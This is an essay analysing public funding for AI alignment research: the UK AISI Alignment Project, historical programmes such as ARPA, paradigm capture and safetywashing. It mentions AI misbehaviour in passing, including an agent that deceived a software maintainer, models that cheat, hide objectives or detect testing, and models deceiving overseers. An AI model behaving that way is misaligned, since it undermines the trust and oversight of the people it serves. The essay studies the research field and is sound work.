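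If AISI had spent all of the Alignment Project's £27 million on redirecting scientists at this price, it could have moved 18 of them. An extra $1 million a year is about £750,000, so each scientist would cost £1.5 million if a move lasts two years. Moving the leaders of all 60 projects would cost £90 million. These estimates assume that a computer scientist costs as much to move as a biologist, that alignment is one standard deviation from the scientist's usual work, and that prices haven't risen since the study.

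Theorists need no laboratory, and if moving each one to alignment cost a quarter as much, the fund could move 72. But a string theorist or an auction economist would have to change topic by more than one standard deviation, and if that doubled the cost per theorist, the fund could move only 36.

AISI paid much less than Myers's price. The average grant was about £450,000, so an applicant with a one-in-13 chance of winning could expect about £34,000 from applying. More than 800 teams applied anyway. Applying took little effort because the first outline was short, but the number of applications also suggests that many applicants already worked close to alignment or wanted to try it. A fund open to the whole world doesn't have to persuade the typical scientist to change direction, because it can draw on the unusual ones who need little persuading.

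UK AISI also made the field easier to enter in ways that a larger grant would not, by offering grant-holders cloud computing and an alignment expert to discuss ideas with throughout the project. The expert could save a newcomer months of finding out which questions others have already tried to answer.

Much of the cost of changing subject comes at the start, which favours long commitments. If a mathematician loses £200,000 in productive time while learning a new field, a two-year grant has to make up for £100,000 a year, but a ten-year post only £20,000. The cost should be lowest for doctoral students, who have little earlier work to abandon.

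### Computers, crystals and nanotubes

Three American programmes created or renamed whole fields, and they bought quite different things.

In 1962 ARPA hired the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider to run what became its Information Processing Techniques Office. The office gave large, flexible grants to groups at a few universities, including MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon). The grants paid for expensive computers and for the graduate students who learned to build things with them. Robert Taylor, who ran the office in the late 1960s, brought its principal investigators together every year and arranged separate meetings for the students. Although the office had concentrated its money in a few places, many of those students became professors elsewhere.

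ARPA doesn't deserve all the credit for computer science. Purdue founded its department in 1962, before Licklider's grants could have had any effect, and universities would have wanted people who understood computers anyway. There is also no similar country without an office like ARPA's computing office to compare with the United States. But the office lasted until 1986, long enough for a student to finish a doctorate, get a post and train students of their own.

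Missiles and reactors needed better materials, which no single department could develop alone, but metallurgists, chemists and physicists worked in separate buildings with separate equipment. From 1960, ARPA contracted with 12 universities to set up interdisciplinary materials laboratories, and helped pay for buildings and shared instruments such as electron microscopes. Physicists could get the crystals they needed from shared facilities and meet metallurgists working there. NSF took over the laboratories in 1972 and kept supporting materials centres afterwards.

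There was some relabelling too. Northwestern's metallurgists had renamed their department "materials science" before ARPA's contract arrived. The new name and the new work reinforced each other, because shared equipment gave people from different departments a reason to collaborate.

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in the 2001 budget year, is largely a label for spending by many agencies, each of which reports how much of its own research counts as nanotechnology. That gives agencies and researchers an incentive to count generously. David Berube argued in *Nano-Hype* (2006) that much of the work sold as nanotechnology was ordinary materials science. Stine Grodal's history of the field, *Field Expansion and Contraction* (2018), describes how scientists and entrepreneurs adopted the label as it began to attract resources.

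The US Government Accountability Office (2008) checked 119 projects from the 2006 budget year that agencies had listed as research mainly on the health, safety and environmental risks of nanotechnology. It found that 22 of them were about something else, such as using nanotechnology to clean up pollution. Alignment funders could easily make the same mistake by counting research that uses AI to make software safer as research on making AI safe.

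Renamed work can still be useful. In 1977, Cornell opened a national facility for building very small structures, and ten years later it changed the facility's name to refer to nanofabrication. Researchers from other universities could use the machines both before and after the change.

| Programme | What it mainly paid for | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| ARPA's computing office | Research groups, computers, students, meetings | 1962 to 1986 |
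| Materials laboratories | Buildings, shared instruments, research groups, students | ARPA from 1960, NSF from 1972 |
| National Nanotechnology Initiative | Projects, centres and facilities across many agencies | Since 2001 |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Projects | Two rounds of grants |
| Alignment Project | Projects, computing, expert advice | One round so far |

The computing and materials programmes succeeded, and historians write less about fields that funders tried and failed to build. These programmes show that funding posts, students and equipment for a decade or more can help to build a field, but not how often it does. Neither public alignment programme in the table has offered support for that long.

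### How many people work on alignment?

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, roughly 600 of them on technical research. His estimate for 2022 was 400, including 300 technical researchers. Alignment is only part of technical safety research, so the number working on it must be smaller.

Counts of papers suggest a much bigger field. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (2024) found about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, an average of 5,000 a year and around 2% of all AI research. If McAleese's 300 technical researchers had written them all, each would have published about 17 papers a year. The Observatory was clearly counting a broader set of people, including many who would call their subject robustness or reliability. Comparing an early count of researchers with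 a later count that used the broader definition could therefore show rapid growth even if no scientist had changed subject.

The Alignment Project could noticeably increase the smaller count, McAleese's 600. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year, including overheads, the project's £27 million would pay for 135 people for two years. That would add more than a fifth to the count if all of them were new to the field and none of the money went on computing. One grant, to the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, pays for five full-time researchers for two years. At the same rate, that would cost £1 million, the largest grant AISI offered.

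### Who was new?

UK AISI wanted to widen the field. It invited researchers from disciplines ranging from computer science to cognitive science, and *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says the institute deliberately concentrated on areas that the AI safety community underrates. One way to check whether this brought in newcomers is to look at the project leaders' previous work.

The table covers six of the 60 projects. AISI publicised three of them, the ELLIS Institute announced one, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* reported the other two.

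| Project | Leaders or founder | Earlier work on alignment or AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Yoshua Bengio | Yes; founded LawZero to do it |
| Rules and incentives for AI | Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris | None obvious; economists |
| Predictable training | Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli | Ganguli yes; Silverstein, a theoretical physicist, none obvious |
| A mathematical model of misalignment | Ben Van Roy | Yes; flaws in learning from human feedback |
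| What data reveal honest human preferences | John Duchi | Nearby; making models robust to unfamiliar or hostile data |
| Whether models know they are being tested | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping | Yes; attacks on language models and their safeguards |

Six of the ten people had clearly worked on alignment or AI safety before, three appear to be new to it, and Duchi is somewhere in between. A funder could easily mistake an experienced alignment researcher for a newcomer. Ganguli, for example, is a physicist and neuroscientist by background at Stanford, but Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* names him among the recipients of $16.6 million in alignment grants in April 2022, almost four years before AISI's award.

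This sample is too small and unrepresentative to give a rate for the whole fund. AISI picked its three examples for variety, so newcomers are probably more common in the table than among the 60. Only one of the six projects, the economists', has no leader with a background in safety or a neighbouring subject. Even if the six were a random sample, the true share of such projects could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to more than half.

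Experienced leaders can also recruit newcomers. Four of the five researchers on the ELLIS grant might be fresh graduates from another field, and a list of leaders wouldn't show it. Grants to experienced researchers aren't wasted either, since Ganguli may now be doing work he couldn't have afforded otherwise. AISI has a full list of awards and could have asked each team member what they worked on in the previous three years. Without those answers, it can't tell how much it enlarged the field, only how much alignment research it paid for.

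### When better AI passes for safer AI

Results can be relabelled, just as researchers can. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting work as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves a model's other qualities. A company might train a larger model, find that it scores higher on a safety test, and announce progress on safety, even though the score rose only because the model is more capable overall.

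Ren and colleagues tested how common this problem could be. They collected dozens of models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. From these they calculated a single capability score for each model, using the combination of tests on which the models differed most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in chat models' results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how closely the rankings agreed.

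If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for capability and 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 on a safety test, the correlation between the rankings is 0.9, and the test adds very little information beyond the capability score. A correlation near zero would mean the test measures something else. A negative correlation would mean more capable models tend to be less safe by that measure.

For alignment, Ren and colleagues used two tests of how well a chatbot's answers please people:

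| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing power used in training |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, in which AI judges mark conversations | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between two anonymous answers | 0.62 | 0.62 |

For comparison, ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that the two alignment tests largely measure capability. A public funder that paid for higher scores on them would mostly be paying for capability, which the companies already sell.

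The finding is more damaging to these tests than to alignment as a subject. Few people who worry about a deceptive superintelligence would expect to detect one by having people vote for the chatbot they prefer. A high correlation with capability shows that a property will probably improve without a special grant. It doesn't show that the property is unimportant, since more capable models may be safer in some respects. A low correlation doesn't make a test good, because random scores would also have one.

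The researchers, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, recommended that anyone publishing a safety test report its correlation with capability. They also found that intuition was a poor guide to which tests would correlate with capability, so a review panel can't rely on reading the proposal. Some of the same researchers followed the recommendation in 2025 with the MASK benchmark, which measures whether a model says what it believes under pressure separately from whether its beliefs are true. They found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. A grant to improve honesty as MASK measures it would therefore be harder to satisfy just by using a bigger model.

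Funders have been slower to respond. NSF's 2023 call had already ruled out proposals that improved safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, but the five criteria AISI published for its first outlines included no such rule. AISI could ask any team that promises a better score on a safety test to show how much of the gain a more capable model would achieve without the new method. The calculation takes little work once the models' scores are public. It wouldn't apply to a theorem about debate, because a theorem has no score.

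### From Whitehall to Berkeley

Geoffrey Irving joined AISI in April 2024. He explained in *Why I joined AISI* that technical work close to policy had an even greater shortage of senior people than safety work in general. All but one of the people he consulted thought AISI was the better choice. Two years later, he announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he would start a nonprofit.

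Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau also left AISI's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project, and co-founded Resolution (launched as Sequent). More of the team joined them. The other founders came from Timaeus, one of the groups ARIA had funded. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, with many in Berkeley and others working remotely from cities including London and Melbourne.

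Coefficient Giving promised Resolution $160 million (about £119 million), more than four times what the Alignment Project awarded. The basic grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the funding six weeks after the first conversation, while AISI took more than six months from launching its fund to announcing the first grants.

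One can read this as a success for public money. The government gave Irving two years to assemble a team, and the fund they ran showed that hundreds of groups wanted to work on alignment. Resolution's founders say the collaboration between AISI's team and Timaeus was one of the main reasons they joined forces. A much richer donor then paid to expand the work. Resolution intends to publish openly by default, after checking for dangerous uses, so Britain will benefit from most of what it learns. In *Import AI 461*, Jack Clark welcomed an organisation independent enough to raise the alarm about the leading companies, although he co-founded one of them, Anthropic.

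This reading has the same weakness as a funder's claim to credit for its grant-holders' papers. Irving had worked on alignment for years before AISI hired him, and Coefficient was already the field's largest donor, so they might have created something like Resolution without the British government. The partnership with Timaeus is the best evidence that public money made a difference, but that evidence comes from the people who formed the partnership.

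The less flattering reading is that the government started something it couldn't sustain. Within months of the first awards, AISI had lost its chief scientist and several of the people who ran the fund, and had dropped its plan for a second round that year. NSF's programme had closed after two rounds, and ARIA had shifted most of its effort into secure software. A university deciding whether to create a permanent alignment post would notice that none of these funders had promised to still be funding the field in five years.

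Irving's family reasons for leaving are weak evidence about AISI as an employer, and no science policy could have removed them. But they don't explain why his colleagues left too. Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, and it can move faster than a government department. AISI still has many other technical staff and more money on the way, so it may rebuild the team. Until then, AISI will find it harder to give 60 grant-holders the expert support it advertised.

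ARPA's computing office lost people in much the same way. Taylor left in 1969 and soon after helped build Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, where he recruited many researchers whom ARPA had funded. A field can survive losing its best people to a richer employer if somebody is still training their successors. Computer science survived because universities by then had computer science departments with students.

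Nobody has clearly taken on that job in alignment. Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders concede that this could reduce opportunities for such researchers. They also say that a shortage of experienced researchers already makes it hard to spend the money available. By recruiting from AISI, they have eased their own shortage but worsened AISI's. So far, public money seems to have helped produce a strong organisation but not a field.

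Students would be the cheapest people to redirect. If a doctorate costs £140,000 over four years, £27 million would pay for about 190 students, provided universities could find enough supervisors. Most of these students would finish after 2030, too late to help if Irving's shorter forecast for superintelligence is right. Two- or three-year posts for recent PhD graduates in related subjects would cost more per person, but the first recruits could be working on alignment within a year.

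## Does public funding entrench the prevailing approach?

Paradigm capture is the tendency of funding to flow to the approach already dominant among the people who advise a funder, review its proposals or contribute to its budget. It doesn't require bad faith, since a reviewer who has spent ten years on an approach probably chose it because it looked promising, and will honestly describe it that way. Training can reinforce the pattern. The people who train the first alignment students will also teach them what counts as good work, so if a funder supports only one approach, those students may later favour it when they review proposals.

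### Four routes to capture

Councils are most at risk of entrenching the prevailing approach through their reviewers. If 70% of qualified reviewers belong to one school of thought and a council picks three at random, that school will have a majority on the panel 78% of the time. With nine reviewers, this rises to 90%, so adding reviewers makes the dominant school more likely to get its way.

An ARPA-style agency relies on the convictions of its programme directors. Judging by ARIA's project titles, 21 of the 22 theory teams in its Safeguarded AI programme work on the mathematics of specifying and proving safety. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, chose that approach before anyone applied. But hardly any AI company was publishing on it, so the programme, though narrow, slightly broadened the field. The risk of entrenching the prevailing approach is greater if an agency hires its directors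 from the dominant school, or if nobody else funds the field.

A prize's metric can favour one research method. If a government offers a prize for the lowest rate of lies in test conversations, a team can win by retraining a model but not by discovering why models lie.

Companies that co-fund research can narrow what a field studies even if they don't score proposals, because they also control the most capable models and much of the computing power. *Towards Industrial Convergence*, a 2025 paper on the norms of AI research, reports that companies built all ten of the largest models of 2023. A group with free credits for a company's model can usually send it questions and record the answers, but can't inspect or alter its internal workings. The group will therefore tend to propose tests of behaviour, even if it would have preferred to study something else. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance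 Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) adds that academic partnerships with AI companies typically restrict access tightly and require the company's approval to publish.

### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

The best evidence comes from an experiment at an American medical school, reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues collected 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease. They asked 142 of the school's researchers to score 15 randomly assigned proposals each, out of ten, without knowing who wrote them. A librarian assigned standard medical keywords to each proposal, and the proposal was rated more novel the more pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature.

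Novel proposals scored lower. A linear estimate puts the most novel proposal 2.7 points below the least novel, after adjusting for factors such as subject and the author's record. But most of the drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals, and among conventional proposals, slightly more novelty raised the score. *Evaluating Novelty* (2017), a study of panels that choose research and development projects, likewise found that organisations favour moderate novelty.

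Suppose a funder receives 800 equally good proposals, 160 of them highly novel, and funds the 60 with the best scores. Without bias, about 12 of the winners would be highly novel. The straight-line estimate is that a proposal at the 90th percentile for novelty scores 1.1 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations, below one at the median. If reviewers marked down all 160 by that much, only about six would win. The loss could be larger in practice, because averaging reviewers' scores reduces random disagreement but not a penalty that every reviewer applies.

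The weak point in that calculation is the assumption that the proposals were equally good. Boudreau and colleagues could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was, and they accept that the most novel ideas may have been worse on average. Their novelty estimate also uses only the 689 scores, out of 2,130, that were given to proposals from inside the university.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own work, by about one point between the closest and the most distant. This contradicts the simplest account of capture. They think specialists notice more flaws, so a panel of interpretability researchers might be hardest on interpretability proposals. However, the experiment measured closeness by subject, not by allegiance. Two researchers can both study debate between AI models and disagree about whether it will ever work.

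A funder that judges projects by their early results may repeat the reviewers' mistake. Nesvisky (2016) summarises a study by Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan, who found that highly novel papers have less impact than others at first but more later. Renewing alignment grants based on two years of citations would probably favour familiar approaches.

### Stars and crowded fields

Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leading scientists lived. After a death, the deceased scientist's collaborators published much less in the subfield, while people who had never worked with that scientist published about 8% more, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

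Few of these stars sat on grant committees or edited journals when they died, so most weren't keeping rivals out directly. Outsiders may have been reluctant to challenge them. But fewer newcomers arrived where the star's former collaborators controlled grants or journals, which suggests that gatekeepers matter. The 8% effect is modest, and alignment's leading figures disagree in public, which should make any one of them easier to challenge.

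A field's size can also entrench its established work. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that as a field grows, citations concentrate on already famous papers. In electrical engineering, the most cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest that researchers with too much to read rely on well-known work.

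Alignment is still far below that size, but the wider field of AI safety is growing quickly. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 (about 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,290). Over the same period, agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions, grew only from about six papers to about eight. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because almost all the growth was in other topics.

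Silva also found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics. A reviewer trained on that literature could easily come to see such scores as the normal form of evidence, and a theorem about debate as unfinished work.

### Has AI research narrowed?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used software to sort AI preprints by topic and measured how evenly research was spread among the topics. They found that the diversity of topics had stagnated even as the field expanded. Research involving companies was narrower and more influential than purely academic research, and it concentrated on forms of deep learning that need a lot of data and computing power.

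One economic argument is that researchers have an incentive to join the prevailing approach. Those who do can use its existing software, data and hardware, while a researcher who maintains an alternative bears the full burden of work that mostly benefits others. The argument for public funding of alignment is much the same, except that here the undersupplied good is a variety of approaches.

Later studies also suggest that AI research has narrowed. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) divides AI research into 150 topics and finds that inequality between them fell until about 2012 and then rose, possibly because of deep learning. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that the number of papers on large language models at one language conference rose from almost none to about 445 in 2025, while older subjects such as machine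 translation stopped growing. But new subtopics multiplied within language-model research, so counting only broad topics can exaggerate the narrowing.

None of these studies isolates the effect of public money. They show that research was already concentrating, so a government that funded approaches in their current proportions would reinforce the trend.

### The Lighthill Report

Britain's best-known top-down attempt to correct AI research began in 1972, when the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician at Cambridge, to assess the field. He approved of automation for practical tasks and of computer models of the brain, but criticized the work meant to connect them, particularly general-purpose robots. Donald Michie's group at Edinburgh had built such a robot, which could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts.

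Lighthill argued that methods which worked on toy problems failed on real ones because the possibilities multiply too fast. With 30 options at each step, there are 810,000 possible sequences after four steps and more than 650 billion after eight. Researchers had also promised far more than they delivered. The council published his report in 1973 alongside replies from AI researchers, then cut its support for AI research, which survived at only a few universities.

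Lighthill was right about the multiplying possibilities, but the council had no better approach in mind and didn't move the money to one. Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, was then a doctoral student at Edinburgh, working on them against his supervisor's advice. He found little support in Britain afterwards and left for California. Blaming Lighthill for this would be too simple, since American funders weren't keen on neural networks either. But a council trying to correct the prevailing approach might have looked for people like Hinton.

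The Haldane principle gave AI researchers no protection because the decision came from a research council, not a minister. The advice was also less independent than it looked. The historian Jon Agar (2020) found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, and he traces the report's criticisms to Lighthill's lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Relying on one outsider whom the funder chose and briefed is a poor safeguard against capture. The government returned to AI in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, largely because it feared Japanese competition.

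### Strategic Computing

The same year, DARPA started Strategic Computing, a program that spent about $1 billion over a decade. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman recount its history in *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA wanted a driverless vehicle for the army, an electronic adviser for fighter pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles. All three were to draw on advances in fields such as computer vision, speech recognition and expert systems, which apply rules that programmers collect from human specialists.

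Expert systems were already the fashionable approach, and the laboratories that DARPA had supported for twenty years were leading it. DARPA added deadlines and a great deal of money. The systems proved brittle outside the situations their rules covered. In 1987 the mathematician Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office. He judged expert systems to be little more than clever programming and cut AI funding sharply, so funding again followed one director's conviction.

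In speech recognition, by contrast, DARPA gave laboratories the same recordings and scored their programs on the same test. Kai-Fu Lee, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, abandoned expert rules and used statistics instead. His supervisor, Raj Reddy, preferred the rules but supported him. Lee's program recognised about 96% of words on a test with a vocabulary of roughly 1,000, and statistical methods soon took over the field. A company, IBM, had kept this rival approach alive since the 1970s.

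The rival approach also benefited from DARPA's equipment. Carnegie Mellon had a computerised van for its work on the driverless vehicle, and in 1989 Dean Pomerleau reported using the van to test a small neural network that had learned to steer from simulated pictures of roads.

So Strategic Computing entrenched one paradigm and helped to overturn another. The difference was that speech programs could be tested on whether they recognised words, whatever theory their authors held. This shared test let researchers show doubters that an unfashionable method worked. Alignment has no such test for its central question, which makes directing research from above riskier. Some smaller questions can be tested this way, such as whether a method can find an objective that someone has planted in a model.

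### Which approaches won public money?

Companies' published work gives a rough picture of the prevailing approach. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) groups 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, with 31 papers, was on improving how models learn from human feedback, and the second largest, with 19, was on interpretability.

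The table compares those papers with 35 public awards. Nine of these are among the Alignment Project's 60 awards. The discussion of newcomers to the field covered six of the nine, and Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, announced two more. In one, Linglong Kong is testing a statistical way to correct a model that has started to cheat, and in the other, Bei Jiang is estimating failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) reports the ninth, which went to two economists studying misalignment and trust between people and AI.

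| Approach | Alignment Project (9 of 60) | Safeguarded AI theory teams | NSF's safety programme (alignment projects only) | Companies' papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 1 | 1 | 1 | No separate category |
| Interpretability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Training methods | 4 | 0 | 2 | 43 |
| Formal proof | 0 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Social science | 2 | 0 | 0 | Not counted |
| Testing | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Several of these | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

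Many projects could go in more than one row. LawZero's Scientist AI, for example, counts as a training method here, although it is also a new design for a whole system. The nine Alignment Project awards are ones that were publicised, so they may not represent the other 51.

Even so, the public awards differ from the companies' research, though this variety has depended heavily on the director of one programme, Safeguarded AI. Formal proof accounts for 22 of the 35 public awards, compared with two of the companies' 80 papers. Nearly all of those 22 come from Safeguarded AI, which has since turned mostly to secure software. Among the other 13 awards, training methods are the most common subject, with six, much as they are at the companies.

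The zeros for interpretability are misleading. NSF's $9 million research platform at Northeastern exists largely for interpretability research, and a third of AI Forge's first challenges concern it. Interpretability may also need public money more than it used to. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up the most ambitious version of this research, though according to *Position* (2026), a paper on verifying claims about AI safety, Anthropic has not.

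UK AISI tried to avoid the prevailing mix by favouring areas it thought the field underrated, and Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists subjects ranging from information theory to methods for adjusting trained models. But many of the questions in its agenda were about debate and related ideas, which its own staff had worked on, so the institute could still promote the approaches it already preferred.

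Steering public research towards gaps is also difficult because companies fill them. Delaney and colleagues named three neglected areas where they didn't expect companies' incentives to grow much: interactions between AI systems, safety by design, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. The next year, Anthropic ran its exercise with a hidden objective, which was model-organism research.

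### Are current models the right target?

A sceptic could say that worry about variety is misplaced. Companies are building large language models, the agent that deceived a software maintainer ran on one, and superintelligence may arrive within a few years. On that view, funding other kinds of AI pays for systems nobody will use. The weaknesses of deep learning that Klinger and colleagues list, such as its trouble with unfamiliar situations, seem less serious now that large language models write software and prove hard theorems.

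That is a good argument for studying language models, but a much weaker one for studying them in only one way, because debate, interpretability, control and the economics of incentives all apply to the systems companies are building now. Klinger and colleagues worried about too little variety in AI designs, whereas an alignment funder mostly needs a variety of ways to make one design safe.

The case for funding a less likely approach depends on how much difference extra money would make. Companies may already spend so much on the prevailing approach that another £20 million would raise the chance of solving alignment by only, say, 0.3 percentage points. The same sum might raise a neglected approach's chance of working from 1% to 5%, which helps only if the prevailing approach fails. If the chance of that failure is 50%, funding the neglected approach adds two percentage points to the chance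 of solving alignment, nearly seven times as much. The prevailing approach would be the better use of the £20 million only if it were more than 92.5% likely to succeed without it.

These numbers are invented, and the comparison assumes that the two approaches fail for unrelated reasons. If both would fail because models learn to deceive their overseers, the neglected one is worth much less. An approach that needs ten years is also worth less if the deadline is very short. But someone can think the prevailing approach is the most promising and still want public money to go elsewhere.

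### Keeping rivals alive

The most direct remedy is to reserve a share of each round for approaches outside the mainstream. A fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million would be £5.4 million, enough for 12 average grants. Someone has to define "outside the mainstream", and applicants will describe their work to fit the definition. A funder could use a recent count of companies' papers and reserve the money for approaches with, say, less than 5% of them. It should also carry the money over if no proposal is sound, because otherwise it would have to fund weak work.

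Panels that mix schools of thought are worth having but won't do enough by themselves. The Alignment Project's seven advisers include two specialists in theoretical computer science, two cognitive scientists and the head of a nonprofit that works on control, though nobody known mainly for interpretability. That is a reasonable spread for a body that guides a fund's direction. But if reviewers of every school mark down very unfamiliar ideas, mixing the schools won't remove the penalty. It could even make matters worse if the panel averages its scores, because more proposals will divide the reviewers. A mixed panel therefore has a greater need for something like a golden ticket, which lets one reviewer get a proposal funded despite the others' scores.

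Several independent funders would probably help more. If an unorthodox proposal has a 10% chance with any one funder, and four funders decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 34%. If the four pool their money and make one decision, the chance falls back to 10%. UK AISI names 16 organisations behind the Alignment Project, including ARIA and UKRI, but applicants faced one agenda and one selection process. The coalition raised more money, but proposals got fewer independent judgements. Separate calls would mean more paperwork, and they would add little if the same few experts reviewed for all of them. UKRI could begin with a small open call for alignment research, with reviewers AISI doesn't use.

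Publishing co-funders' scores costs almost nothing and would show whether a company consistently marked down one approach. It wouldn't help researchers who never applied because they couldn't get access to the models they needed. To help them, a government would have to negotiate access without letting the companies help choose the projects.

Fixed end dates are harder to get right. The study of star scientists who died suggests that newcomers enter a field when established figures leave, and ARPA-style agencies already replace their directors every few years. But building a field takes posts that last a decade. A funder can do both by setting end dates for the research agenda and the people who choose it, while giving researchers long-term posts. A theorist hired in 2027 could then count on a job until 2037, by which time new people would have taken over funding decisions at least twice.
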